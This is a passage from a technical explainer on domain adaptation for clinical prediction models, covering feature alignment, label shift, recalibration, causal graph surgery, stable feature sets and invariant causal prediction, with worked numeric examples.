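A "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the site classifier lets ordinary training software do all this at once. It passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient, the signal used to update the extractor, by −α on the way back. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) points out that without the reversal, training would make the features of the two sites less alike, because that makes the sites easier to classify. After training, the outcome predictor can be applied to target patients without the site classifier.

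Moment matching replaces the site classifier with a formula. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between source and target in the average of any function from a chosen class. With a kernel K, the measure of similarity from the last section, its square is

average K(source, source) + average K(target, target) − 2 × average K(source, target)

The maximum mean discrepancy between two sites is zero when patients are, on average, as similar to patients at the other site as to those at their own. Kernel mean matching reduces it by reweighting the source patients, whereas alignment adds it to the training loss so that the model learns features that reduce it.

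Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares the source and target only on the spread of their features and the correlations between them. It transforms the source features to match the target on both, and the modeller then trains on the transformed values. For a single feature with a standard deviation of 2 in the source and 3 in the target, the transformation multiplies the source values by 1.5.

Which statistics to match depends on the kind of shift. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, simulated two sites whose features had the same averages but different spreads. Matching the averages therefore gave the same error as no alignment. Matching averages, standard deviations and lower quartiles together reduced the error, as did MMD.

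### When aligned features mislead

Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which one model is perfect at both sites until their features are aligned. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and Y is 1 for those above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and Y is 1 for those below 1½. The rule "Y is 1 between −½ and 1½" is right for every patient at both sites, so λ* is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the features perfectly, since both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But Y is now 1 above ½ at the source and below ½ at the target. Any prediction for a given value is right at one site and wrong at the other, so a model's two error rates sum to 100%. A model that is perfect at the source is wrong about every target patient, and λ* has risen from 0 to 1.

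The input could be the blood level of a drug that works only within a certain range. Some patients at the source hospital get too little, and some at the target hospital get too much. Rescaling each hospital's readings to run from 0 to 1 may look like harmless preparation, but it would be enough to reverse the relation between drug level and effect from one hospital to the other.

Features can also lose information. An extractor that gives every patient the same value aligns the sites perfectly but is useless, and its high source error would reveal the problem. A partial loss is harder to notice. In the last section's example of two hospitals that differ only in their age mix, features that leave out age give an average risk of 16% at the source and 34% at the target, so P(Y|Z) differs between the sites even though P(Y|X) is the same. Alignment encourages this loss because age helps distinguish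 the hospitals. According to Zhao and colleagues, Johansson and colleagues (2019) independently found that aligned features are not enough and derived a bound that accounts for the information lost when g cannot be reversed.

Zhao and colleagues give a bound that replaces λ* with the average difference between the two sites in P(Y = 1 | Z) and uses a slightly different distance. The new term is 18 percentage points in the age example and 100 in the example with reversed labels. It is easier to interpret than λ* because it does not depend on the class of models, but calculating it still requires outcomes from the target.

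### The prevalence objection

A difference in prevalence limits alignment even if no labels are reversed. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at the source hospital and 40% at the target hospital. If the features are fully aligned, any rule based on them flags the same share of patients, q, at both hospitals. At least |q − 0.10| of the predictions are then wrong at the source, and at least |q − 0.40| at the target. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 30 percentage points, whatever q is. A model that is perfect at the source flags 10% of the target's patients and misses at least three quarters of those who are ill.

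Partial alignment relaxes the limit. If the shares of records that a rule flags can differ by up to d between the hospitals, the error rates at the two hospitals must sum to at least 0.30 − d. A model that is perfect at both hospitals therefore needs d to be at least 0.30, so a site classifier using its features could identify the correct hospital for at least 65% of records in an equal mixture. When prevalence differs this much, a site classifier that can do no better than chance indicates that the features have lost information about the disease.

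Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (distance between outcome distributions − distance between feature distributions)²

The bound applies when the outcome distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. With full alignment and the prevalences above, it guarantees a sum of only about 4.6 points, much less than the 30 from direct counting, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always tight. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) nevertheless calls aligning features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. This seems too strong for small differences. If prevalence is 10% at one hospital and 12% at the other, direct counting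 gives a minimum of 2 points, which may be acceptable if alignment removes the effect of a new scanner.

Zhao and colleagues also trained adversarial networks on three datasets of handwritten and photographed digits, which contain each digit in different proportions. In all four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose rapidly in fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* notes that the effect was more apparent when the proportions differed more. Stopping training early would help, but it is impossible to tell when target accuracy has peaked without target labels.

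### Aligning within each class

The natural solution is to align P(Z|Y) instead of P(Z), comparing ill patients with ill patients and healthy with healthy. Suppose that a shadow on the X-ray appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients at both hospitals. If 10% of patients are ill at the source and 40% at the target, the shadow appears in 17% of all patients at the source and 38% at the target. Ordinary alignment would try to reduce this gap and so weaken a good feature, whereas alignment within each class would leave the feature alone.

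When prevalence differs between sites, no useful feature can be aligned both within each class and overall. If a shadow's rate among ill patients is the same at both sites, and so is its rate among healthy patients, its overall rate can match only if the shadow is as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, in which case it doesn't help tell them apart.

Nobody knows which target patients are ill. One solution is to estimate the target's prevalence, apply label-shift weights to the source, and then align. Here the weights would be 4 for ill patients and about 0.67 for healthy ones, and the shadow would appear in 38% of the weighted source, as it does at the target. However, the usual estimate of prevalence assumes that P(Z|Y) is already the same at both sites, which is what the alignment is supposed to achieve. Another solution is to use the model's predictions as labels, but if these are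 wrong, the method may align ill patients with healthy ones.

Chen and Bühlmann give an example in which no method could succeed with unlabelled data alone. An outcome Y produces an input X = 2Y + noise, and at the target an unknown constant may have been added to Y, to X or to both. The average of X at the target is 3. The average of Y could have risen to 1.5 with no other change, it could have risen to 1 with 1 added to X, or it could have stayed at 0 with 3 added to X. The distribution of X is the same in all three cases, but the best prediction of Y for a patient with X = 3 is 1.5, 1 or 0 respectively.

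### Learning from several sources

Data from several source sites can narrow down these possibilities, because they show how P(X|Y) tends to vary. Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, use the causal direction to decide what to transfer. If X causes Y and P(Y|X) differs from site to site, the target's inputs say nothing about its own P(Y|X), and the best guess is the average of the source models' predictions. If Y causes X and only prevalence differs, the best prediction is a weighted average:

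weight of source i for a patient with inputs x = α_i P_i(x) / Σ α_j P_j(x)

Here P_i(x) is the probability of such a patient at source i, and the α values are the proportions in which the sources' outcome distributions combine to give the target's. A source therefore gets more weight when such patients are common there.

Zhang and colleagues' main method is for the case in which Y causes X and both P(Y) and P(X|Y) vary. It assumes that each class's input distribution at the target is a mixture of that class's distributions at the sources. For example, pneumonia cases at the new hospital might be distributed like a mixture of 70% hospital A's and 30% hospital B's. The method estimates the mixtures and the prevalence that together best match the distribution of the target's unlabelled inputs, as measured by MMD. With three sources and two classes, it estimates only five free parameters. They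 prove that an exact match recovers the target's P(X, Y), provided that no combination of one class's source distributions can be reproduced from those of the other classes.

Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of using these estimates, including one that adjusts and combines the source classifiers. They compared this method with pooled training on four collections of object photographs, using three as sources each time. It raised accuracy from 49.7% to 62.4% on one collection and from 57.0% to 62.7% on another, but hardly changed it on the other two. Kernel mean matching, which assumes covariate shift, never beat pooled training on these collections. On product reviews, combining the classifiers gave 51.7% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for pooled training. The review test favoured the method, because they built the target by sampling from the same four product categories that served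 as sources.

### Which method for which causal direction

Chen and Bühlmann compared adaptation methods on data from linear causal models in which the sites differ by constants added to some of the variables. Their simplest alignment method is a linear regression on source data whose average prediction must be the same at both sites. The table gives mean squared errors at the target for three of their examples.

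| Causal direction and what shifts | Ordinary regression on source | Regression on causes only | Aligned regression | Best linear model for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y, inputs shift | 0.20 | 0.20 | 16.33 | 0.20 |
| Y → X, inputs shift | 2.60 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Y → X, inputs and outcome shift | 0.20 | 1.20 | 4.07 | 0.04 |

When X causes Y, a shift in the inputs changes the average outcome, here from 2 to −2. The ordinary regression's predictions change with it, but the aligned regression must still predict 2 on average. This gap of 4 accounts for 16 of its squared error of 16.33. The same problem arises when Y causes X and the outcome itself shifts by 2, which adds 4 to the squared error. The prevalence objection therefore also applies to continuous outcomes.

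Alignment does well when Y causes X and only the inputs shift. Two of the three inputs in this example respond to Y. The third does not, but it shifts by the same amount as the others, so the aligned regression subtracts it to cancel the shift. The third input's noise raises the error from 0.04 to 0.09. This increase doesn't depend on the size of the shift, whereas the excess error of the ordinary regression grows with the square of the shift. The inputs shift by 2 here, but the ordinary regression would be better if they shifted by less than about 0.27.

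Under the same conditions, the aligned regression has the same error on the source as on the target. A modeller with several sources can therefore align each with the target and keep the model with the lowest source error, or give more weight to models with lower source errors. This equality also holds only if the outcome has not shifted, so a low source error does not confirm that alignment was appropriate.

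Chen and Bühlmann propose conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM) to deal with shifts in the outcome, Y. It requires at least two labelled sources. It first looks for a combination of inputs whose average, given Y, is the same at every source, and uses this as a stand-in for Y at the target, where Y is unknown. It then removes from each input the part that the stand-in accounts for and aligns only what remains, so a real change in the outcome influences the alignment much less. For example, if the inputs can reduce the variance of Y to a fifth, a shift of 2 in the outcome adds 4/25 = 0.16 to the squared error instead of 4.

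This depends on a stable combination existing, and on the target's inputs shifting only in ways that already appear as differences between the sources. In simulations that met the first condition, and probably the second, CIRM beat pooled training about 95% of the time. It won in only 64 of 100 runs when there was no stable combination, and in the same number when the inputs included both causes and effects of Y. In the latter case, Chen and Bühlmann recommend first regressing Y and its effects on the causes, then adapting the residuals. This won in 96 of 100 runs when the true causes were supplied, but in practice someone would have to know which inputs are causes.

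They also tried the methods on images of digits, altering the images differently at each site. When the change of site affected every digit equally, alignment improved accuracy at the target. When they also removed 80% of the target's images of six digits, aligned models did worse than pooled training, while CIRM did better. These results suggest that the linear theory is useful beyond linear data, although the researchers designed the shifts.

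The results were less encouraging for Amazon reviews, where it was not known how the product categories differed. The task was to predict star ratings from the text, using 14 categories as sources and one as the target. With one exception, the adaptation methods did not beat pooled training.

### Updating with local data

Even a few labelled examples from the target domain can help. When Chen and Bühlmann used 20, 40 or 60 labelled target reviews to choose between pooled training and the adaptation methods, the chosen method was never worse than pooled training and sometimes better. They used the labels only to select a model, but one can also use them to change it.

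Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its probabilities. A common version fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled target patients:

new log-odds = a + b × (old log-odds)

The intercept a raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, and the slope b makes predictions more or less extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%. Estimating these two numbers takes far fewer patients than fitting a whole model. With 500 local patients and a prevalence of 20%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.8 percentage points.

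Recalibration can sometimes correct a shift even when its cause is unknown. Under label shift, a calibrated model's log-odds are wrong by the same amount for everyone, so changing the intercept is enough. Changing the intercept is also enough if heart-rate monitors read five beats per minute too high and the model is a logistic regression. With a coefficient of 0.03 per beat, everyone's log-odds are too high by 0.15, and lowering the intercept by 0.15 corrects this. In a decision tree, the same fault would change the predictions for some patients and not others, so a new intercept would not be enough. Recalibration with a positive slope b doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it cannot help if the model ranks the wrong patients highest.

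Fine-tuning can change the ranking. It starts with the source model's parameters and continues training on labelled target patients, usually in small steps. The model can then learn a changed P(Y|X), but fine-tuning needs more data than recalibration. A sample of 100 patients with a prevalence of 10% contains about ten ill patients, and a large network can memorise them. Updating only the last layer, penalising large changes to the parameters or stopping early reduces this risk. All three keep the model closer to the source, which can lead to negative transfer if the source relation is badly wrong at the target, meaning that the fine-tuned model does worse than one trained on the target patients alone.

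Test-time adaptation updates a model while it is in use, without waiting for outcomes. Some versions adjust the parameters to make the model's predictions more confident. Others use self-training, in which the model labels some target patients and learns from those labels. Chen and Bühlmann describe self-training as one of the earliest adaptation methods and report good results on several image tasks. But if the model starts out wrong about a group of patients, either approach can make it more confident in its errors.

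A simpler version recalculates, on target data, the averages that many networks use to standardise features. Suppose a feature averages 1 in ill patients and 0 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group, and the model flags values above 0.5. The overall average is 0.1 at a source with 10% prevalence and 0.4 at a target with 40% prevalence. If the network subtracts each site's average, the threshold at the target rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on the original scale, and the share of ill patients the model misses rises from 2% to 21%. If prevalence had stayed at 10% and a new device had added 0.3 to every reading, the average would also be 0.4, but subtracting it would be correct. Confirmed diagnoses for 30 target patients would help distinguish the two cases, because about 12 should be ill in the first and 3 in the second.

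## Stable predictors from a known causal graph

The corrections described so far need data from the target, and a developer whose model will be used in hundreds of hospitals usually lacks it. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) argue in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* that the developer should decide before deployment which mechanisms could differ at an unseen hospital, and build a predictor that does not use them.

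This is possible because people often know which parts of a process are policy and which are biology. In the paper's example, lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, while doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Prescribing habits may differ at future hospitals in ways nobody can foresee, but the effects of cancer and aspirin on pain should stay the same.

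Data from one hospital do not reveal this distinction, and pooled training uses whatever predicts well there. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, describe a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The source hospital was more likely to send such patients straight to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, before anyone had received that care, so its low risk estimates for asthma patients were dangerous.

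The approach also does not require the developer to guess how large a shift will be. Methods that protect against shifts up to a chosen size guarantee nothing beyond that size, whereas a predictor that does not use the prescribing policy is unaffected by any change in it. Data from one source hospital can be enough to train the predictor, and the developer can state exactly which changes it withstands. However, the approach discards information that predicts well at the source hospital, and it requires a correct causal graph.

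### Reading stable inputs from the graph

The shift node D points to every variable whose mechanism the developer expects to vary. The developer then looks for sets of inputs that d-separate Y from D. The direct causes of Y are such a set if Y's mechanism stays the same and no unrecorded variable influences both Y and one of its ancestors.

This is because conditioning on Y's direct causes blocks every path from D to Y. If a path enters Y through a direct cause, conditioning on that cause blocks it. Otherwise, the path enters Y through one of Y's effects. Such a path has arrows leading out of both D and Y, so it must contain a collider, where two arrows meet, and the collider nearest to Y is downstream of Y. Because the graph has no cycles, neither this collider nor anything downstream of it can be a cause of Y. We therefore don't condition on any of them, and the path stays blocked.

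A model that predicts a disease only from its causes ignores symptoms, which can be highly informative. Suppose a patient's risk given these causes is 10%, and a symptom appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones with the same causes. Observing the symptom raises the risk to 47%, and its absence lowers it to about 2%. If the disease produces the symptom in the same way at every site, there is no reason to exclude the symptom from the model.

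*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the largest stable set when there are no unrecorded common causes. The set contains all the inputs except the direct effects of Y whose mechanisms shift and everything downstream of those effects. A direct effect with an unchanged mechanism can stay because D can reach it only through its other causes, which are also in the set and block the path. The shifted effects are colliders between D and Y, so they and everything downstream of them must be removed.

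*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) calls this set the "stable blanket" and proves that, under mild conditions, it minimises the mean squared error while generalising across sites. The name comes from the Markov blanket, the set of variables that contains all the information the other variables have about Y.

Kostin and colleagues illustrate the recipe with skin cancer. Their graph has two causes, genetic predisposition and sun exposure, and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in populations with different skin tones, so the model must leave it out. The other belongs in the stable blanket if its mechanism is the same in both populations. If the developer doesn't know whether the mechanism is the same, there are two candidate sets, the causes alone and the causes with that symptom. Unrecorded common causes can make the choice much harder, even if the developer knows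 the whole graph and the shift set. With d inputs, there can be as many as 2^(d/4) stable sets that would become unstable if any input were added, or 1,024 for 40 inputs.

### When no set of inputs is stable

Suppose that disease Y affects both treatment M and lab result C, that treatment also affects the lab result, and that the treatment policy P(M|Y) varies between hospitals. If D denotes the hospital, M is a collider on the path D → M ← Y, so conditioning on M or its effect C opens the path. The stable blanket is therefore empty, and the only stable prediction based on a set of inputs is the prevalence of the disease, which is the same for every patient.

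At both hospitals, 20% of patients are sick. Both treat 90% of their sick patients, but the source hospital treats 10% of its healthy patients and the target hospital treats 60%. Treatment is therefore a strong sign of disease at the source, where 69% of treated patients are sick, but only a weak one at the target, where 27% are. Among treated patients, C is 1 in 50% of the sick and 10% of the healthy.

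The surgery estimator that Subbaswamy and colleagues propose removes the unstable mechanism and keeps the others. The joint distribution is the product of three mechanisms:

P(Y, M, C) = P(Y) × P(M|Y) × P(C|Y, M)

Only the middle one varies. Deleting it and normalising over Y gives

P(Y | C, do(M)) = P(Y) P(C|Y, M) / Σ P(y) P(C|y, M)

where the sum runs over both values of Y. The notation do(M) stands for an intervention that sets M to its observed value without regard to its usual causes. The result is the probability of disease at an imaginary hospital that assigns treatment by lottery. Both remaining factors can be learned at the source.

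For a treated patient with C = 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 if the patient is sick and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if not, so the estimate is 0.10/0.18 = 0.56. The same calculation for a treated patient with C = 0 gives 0.12.

| Treated patient | Source model | Surgery | Truth at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| C = 0 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Surgery is much closer to the truth than the source model, but it isn't exact, because treatment still helps predict disease at the target. For the patient with C = 1, surgery gives odds of 0.10/0.08 = 1.25. The correct odds at a given hospital are 1.25 times the ratio of its treatment rate among the sick to its rate among the healthy. That ratio is 9 at the source, which gives a probability of 0.92, and 1.5 at the target, which gives 0.65. Surgery sets the ratio to 1 everywhere. If the target still treated 90% of its sick patients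 but fewer than about 40% of its healthy ones, the source model would be more accurate than surgery for patients with C = 1.

Importance weights are another way to carry out surgery. Weighting each source patient by 0.5/P(M|Y) turns the source into the hospital with the lottery. Treated sick patients count 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times and treated healthy ones 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. Ordinary training on the weighted data then gives 0.56 for a treated patient with C = 1. The weighted data represent an imaginary hospital, so the method requires no data from the target, but it requires overlap. If the source hospital never treated healthy people, its data would not show how treatment affects their lab results.

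In the aspirin example, doctors respond to smoking, which is not in the data. The same formula still works because smoking affects chest pain only through cancer and aspirin. But if an unrecorded variable such as severity influenced both treatment and the lab result, P(C|Y, M) would change with the policy. The full procedure therefore treats every variable in the shift set as intervened on and goes through all subsets of the remaining inputs, about a million if there are 20. For each subset, an algorithm from causal inference determines whether the resulting prediction can be calculated from the source distribution. The procedure fits the predictions that pass and returns the one with the lowest error on held-out source data.

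Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any predictor the procedure returns is stable, and that if it returns none, no stable surgery estimator exists. They also prove that it succeeds whenever a stable feature set exists and in some cases where none does. For example, when Y's own mechanism shifts, no feature set is stable, not even the empty one. If prevalence also varied in the treatment example, surgery would drop P(Y) too and give the treated patient with C = 1 a risk of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. This prediction is stable, but it is right only where half of the patients are sick and treatment is unrelated to disease, so a developer who knew the target's prevalence would do better to use it.

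In simulations based on the aspirin graph, Subbaswamy and colleagues varied how strongly smoking influenced aspirin use. Pooled regression had the lowest error when this influence was close to its strength at the training sites, but its error grew quickly as the difference increased. Surgery's error stayed stable and was lower than that of a method restricted to stable feature sets, which could only predict the average.

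Their test on real data was less favourable to surgery. They predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, with three seasons as sources and the fourth as the target, in each of two years. They had to guess the graph. Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Anchor regression, which protects against shifts of limited size, was best or tied for best in the other five. Surgery also had the highest error of any method in any test, 54.8 compared with 47.7 for pooled regression. Its guarantee against unexpectedly large errors depends on the graph, which may have been wrong.

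### Subtracting an unstable influence

A year earlier, *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) had proposed correcting the inputs themselves. In its example, meningitis lowers blood pressure, and so do beta blockers. Smoking, which is not in the data, raises the risk of meningitis and leads to heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. Prescribing habits vary, so the prescription is an unstable input. Blood pressure is unstable too, because it depends partly on the prescription.

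The proposed input is the blood pressure the patient would have had without the drug. If beta blockers lower blood pressure by 20 points, a treated patient with a reading of 100 gets an adjusted value of 120. The modeller estimates the drug's effect from source data, removes it from every treated patient's reading, and predicts meningitis from the adjusted value alone. The adjusted value still depends on meningitis but no longer on the prescription.

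This requires the effects to add up without interacting. Suppose the drug lowered blood pressure by 20 points in most people but by 30 in those with meningitis. Subtracting the drug's effect would then require knowing the diagnosis first. Graph surgery does not need this assumption, because it estimates how often each result occurs for every combination of disease and treatment.

Subbaswamy and Saria simulated two hospitals where a chronic condition was associated with the disease in opposite directions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. An ordinary model's AUROC fell from 0.95 at the source to 0.80 at the target, whereas the model with the adjusted reading scored 0.96 at the source and 0.97 at the target. Adding the unstable inputs back to the adjusted reading raised the source score slightly, to 0.97,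 but lowered the target score to 0.92. The benefit depended on estimating the drug's effect well. When the researchers added enough noise to the adjusted readings, the model did worse at the target than one that used the unstable inputs.

They then used records of 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that disturbs blood clotting. To create a shift, they discarded 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. This made treatment look like a sign of sepsis, much as it does at the source hospital in the worked example. They compared the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more cases with fewer false alarms. On similarly biased test data, the ordinary model scored 0.45 and the adjusted model 0.38. On unbiased data, the adjusted model did better, scoring 0.30 compared with 0.24. Although the patient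 records were real, the researchers had designed the shift to match their graph.

### Disabling unstable arrows

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, unify these methods by marking arrows, instead of variables, as unstable. An arrow is unstable if its influence can change between sites. When a variable's whole mechanism shifts, every arrow into it is unstable, but sometimes only one is. For example, hospitals may differ in how doctors respond to a disease but not in how they respond to a patient's smoking. A prediction is stable if Y's mechanism is stable and no open path from the inputs to Y contains an unstable arrow. The methods differ in how much else they remove along with the unstable arrows.

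| Level | What it disables | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a subset of inputs | Every path through the inputs left out, stable or not | Source data only |
| 2. Intervening on a variable (surgery) | All arrows into that variable | A result that can be calculated from source data |
| 3. Counterfactual values | A single arrow | The same, and usually a known form for the mechanisms |

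An example graph shows what information each level can use. Age affects a disease, the disease affects treatment, and both disease and treatment affect a lab result. Unrecorded smoking affects both the disease and the treatment. Only the arrow from disease to treatment is unstable. At level 1, the model can use only age. Surgery lets it also use the lab result, taking the treatment into account, but removes the influences of both disease and smoking on treatment, even though only the disease's influence varies. A level 3 predictor can also use the part of the treatment decision that reflects smoking, which is informative about the disease.

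The levels are nested because every stable feature set can be rewritten as an intervention, and every intervention as a counterfactual. If no stable predictor exists at level 3, none exists at the lower levels. But level 3 is the hardest to put into practice. In the example, removing the disease's influence on a new patient's treatment would require knowing whether the patient has the disease. One can instead imagine a site where a different mechanism replaces the unstable one, and use importance weights to train the model for that site.

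### The worst case and the average

Subbaswamy and colleagues show that, for losses with an upper limit, training for the hardest imaginary site gives the lowest possible error at the worst site. The hardest site is the one where even a correct predictor makes the largest errors. Surgery corresponds to training for a site where the unstable variable takes all its values equally often, regardless of its causes. This isn't generally the hardest site, so surgery does not generally have the lowest worst-case error. It does in special cases proved in the 2019 paper, such as when the surgery prediction does not depend on the variables in the shift set.

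The hardest site is unknown, so the 2022 algorithm searches for it. It alternates between changing the unstable mechanism to increase the model's error and changing the model to reduce that error. It simulates data from each site it tries by reweighting the source data with importance weights, which are the ratio of the new mechanism to the old one.

They tested this on 278,947 visits to an emergency department, 2.3% of which involved sepsis. A model can learn doctors' habits in ordering lab tests instead of the patient's condition. In an earlier study at one hospital, the timing of the order predicted three-year mortality better than the result did for 68% of lab tests. The researchers reweighted test patients to imitate 100 hospitals with different policies for ordering a lactate test. They compared an ordinary model with one predictor from each level, using the Brier score, the average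 squared difference between predicted probability and outcome.

All three stable predictors beat the ordinary model when the association between sepsis and test orders fell well below its source value. The level 3 predictor had the best worst-case score, and its error hardly changed from hospital to hospital. However, its worst case was only slightly better than surgery's, and surgery, unlike the level 3 predictor, improved at hospitals that ordered more tests for septic patients. The researchers conclude that surgery might be preferable on average. Under log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the level 3 predictor, which had been trained for the worst case under a different loss, was worse than surgery throughout.

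The 2019 preprint of this framework uses different experiments to test how often a stable predictor is worth the loss of accuracy near the source. In linear models with normal noise, a stable predictor has the same mean squared error at every site, while an unstable one does better near the source and can do far worse elsewhere. Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated sites where the strength of the unstable arrow varied around its source value of 5. The unstable predictor was better on average when the standard deviation of that strength was below about 3.1, but its worst case was always worse, even when the sites varied little.

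The pattern was similar in the bike-rental data, with one season as the source and the other three as targets. A stable model, which used only humidity and wind speed, had an average squared error of 58 on the target seasons, compared with 51 for a model with all the inputs. But the stable model's errors varied less, with a range of 35 compared with 105. The researchers chose the two stable inputs using held-out data from all the seasons, which a developer without target data could not have done. Their choice also conflicts with the graph in the surgery paper, under which no stable feature set exists in these data.

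Given these results, the choice depends on how different future sites will be and how serious a failure would be. Missing sepsis at one unusual hospital may do more harm than slightly worse predictions at fifty ordinary ones. A shop forecasting bike rentals might reasonably prefer the model with the lower average error.

### What can be carried over to the target

Stable predictors are part of a more general theory, transportability, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011. Researchers use it to determine whether a quantity at the target can be calculated from the graph, the source data and any available target data. The quantity may be the effect of a drug or, as here, the probability of an outcome. A relation that holds at the target without adjustment is directly transportable, and Subbaswamy and colleagues define stability as the corresponding property for prediction.

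Other relations become transportable once the target supplies the missing piece. In the treatment example, a target hospital that knows its own policy can put it back into the product:

P_target(Y | M, C) ∝ P(Y) × P_target(M|Y) × P(C|Y, M)

This gives the correct 0.65 for a treated patient with C = 1. Even unlabelled records would be enough here. Let a and b be the shares of sick and healthy patients whom the target hospital treats. In its records, 66% of all patients are treated, and 13.8% are treated and have C = 1. Therefore 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.66 and 0.1a + 0.08b = 0.138, whose only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. The calculation assumes that prevalence and the lab result's mechanism are the same at both hospitals.

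Without target data, the graph is often not enough to determine a predictor's average loss in the target domain. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates an upper limit instead. The limit is the highest average loss the predictor could have there under any causal model that reproduces the source data and agrees with the graph. Even a predictor that is not stable can therefore have a guaranteed limit on its loss.

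The search is feasible because many different causal models produce the same distributions. If X and Y are both binary and X causes Y, every model is equivalent to one that gives each patient a value of X and one of four rules for Y: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The probabilities of the eight combinations describe the model completely, even if an unrecorded variable influences both X and Y. The method varies these probabilities at all sites together, keeping a mechanism the same at any two sites that share it according to the graph. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks and search by gradient steps. Another algorithm uses the limits to look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error.

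Their example with ten causes shows why a stable feature set may not be the best choice. Y depends on the ten causes and on an unrecorded variable, which also influences another input, W. The mechanism that generates W changes between sites. A third kind of input, Z, copies Y nine times out of ten and W otherwise, at every site. A model that uses the causes and W is almost perfect at both sources but wrong 49% of the time at the target. The causes alone are a stable set, and a model that uses only them is wrong 20% of the time everywhere. Z is not a stable input, because W influences it, but predicting that Y equals Z is wrong only 4% of the time at the target. However W changes, this prediction cannot be wrong more than 10% of the time, because Z copies Y the other 90% of the time. A developer could establish that limit from source data and the graph, before seeing the target.

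## Stable predictors learned from several sites

If nobody can draw a trustworthy causal graph, data from several hospitals may supply part of what is missing. Suppose a blood test predicts a disease strongly at one hospital and weakly at another. The developer then has good reason not to rely on it at a third, even without knowing why the first two differ. A relation that stays the same at ten hospitals with different patients, equipment and policies deserves more trust. Training on pooled data cannot distinguish stable relations from unstable ones. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that machine-learning researchers routinely shuffle data from different places together, which destroys information about what varies between them.

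Comparing sites has two advantages over reading stable inputs from a graph. Data can refute the claim that a relation is stable, whereas a mistake in a graph may go unnoticed until the model fails. The developer also doesn't need to know which mechanisms differ among the source sites. The main weakness is that a relation can hold at every hospital in the training data and still change at the target hospital.

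### Testing every subset of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed invariant causal prediction, a way to find the direct causes of Y from data collected at several sites. Under the conditions given in the last section, the direct causes are themselves a stable feature set. The method therefore looks for all such sets and keeps only what they share. A simple version for linear models has four steps:

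1. Take a subset of the inputs, fit one linear regression of Y on them to the pooled data, and calculate the residuals (outcome minus prediction).
2. Compare each site's residuals with those from all the other sites. Reject the subset if the means or variances differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Do this for every subset, including the empty one, which predicts the same value for everybody.
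4. Return the inputs that belong to every accepted subset.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with yeast, treating unmodified cells as one site and cells with a deleted gene as another. The activity of gene YMR321C varied more in the second group, so the empty subset failed. After accounting for gene YPL273W's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene passed. If every other accepted subset also contains YPL273W, the method returns YPL273W as a cause.

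If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most α, then

P(every returned input is a direct cause of Y) ≥ 1 − α

With probability at least 1 − α, every input the method returns is a direct cause. The set of direct causes is itself one of the tested subsets, and it passes with at least that probability. Whenever it passes, the returned inputs must all belong to it. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, but the method needs no correction for multiple testing, because it can return a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects the set of direct causes.

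In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, Peters and colleagues set α to 0.05, and the method misidentified a variable as a cause in no more than 5% of data sets. Every alternative had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. But the method was the best at finding the complete set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits noise that is not normally distributed.

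The sites can be hospitals, laboratories or experiments. Someone with data from one hospital can also split its records into groups and treat each group as a site. The records can be split by year of admission, for example, but not by the outcome or anything the outcome affects.

### Why the answer is often empty

Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, use an example with three variables, such as three blood measurements in mice. X1 influences Y, and Y influences X3 (Y is their X2):

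X1 → Y → X3

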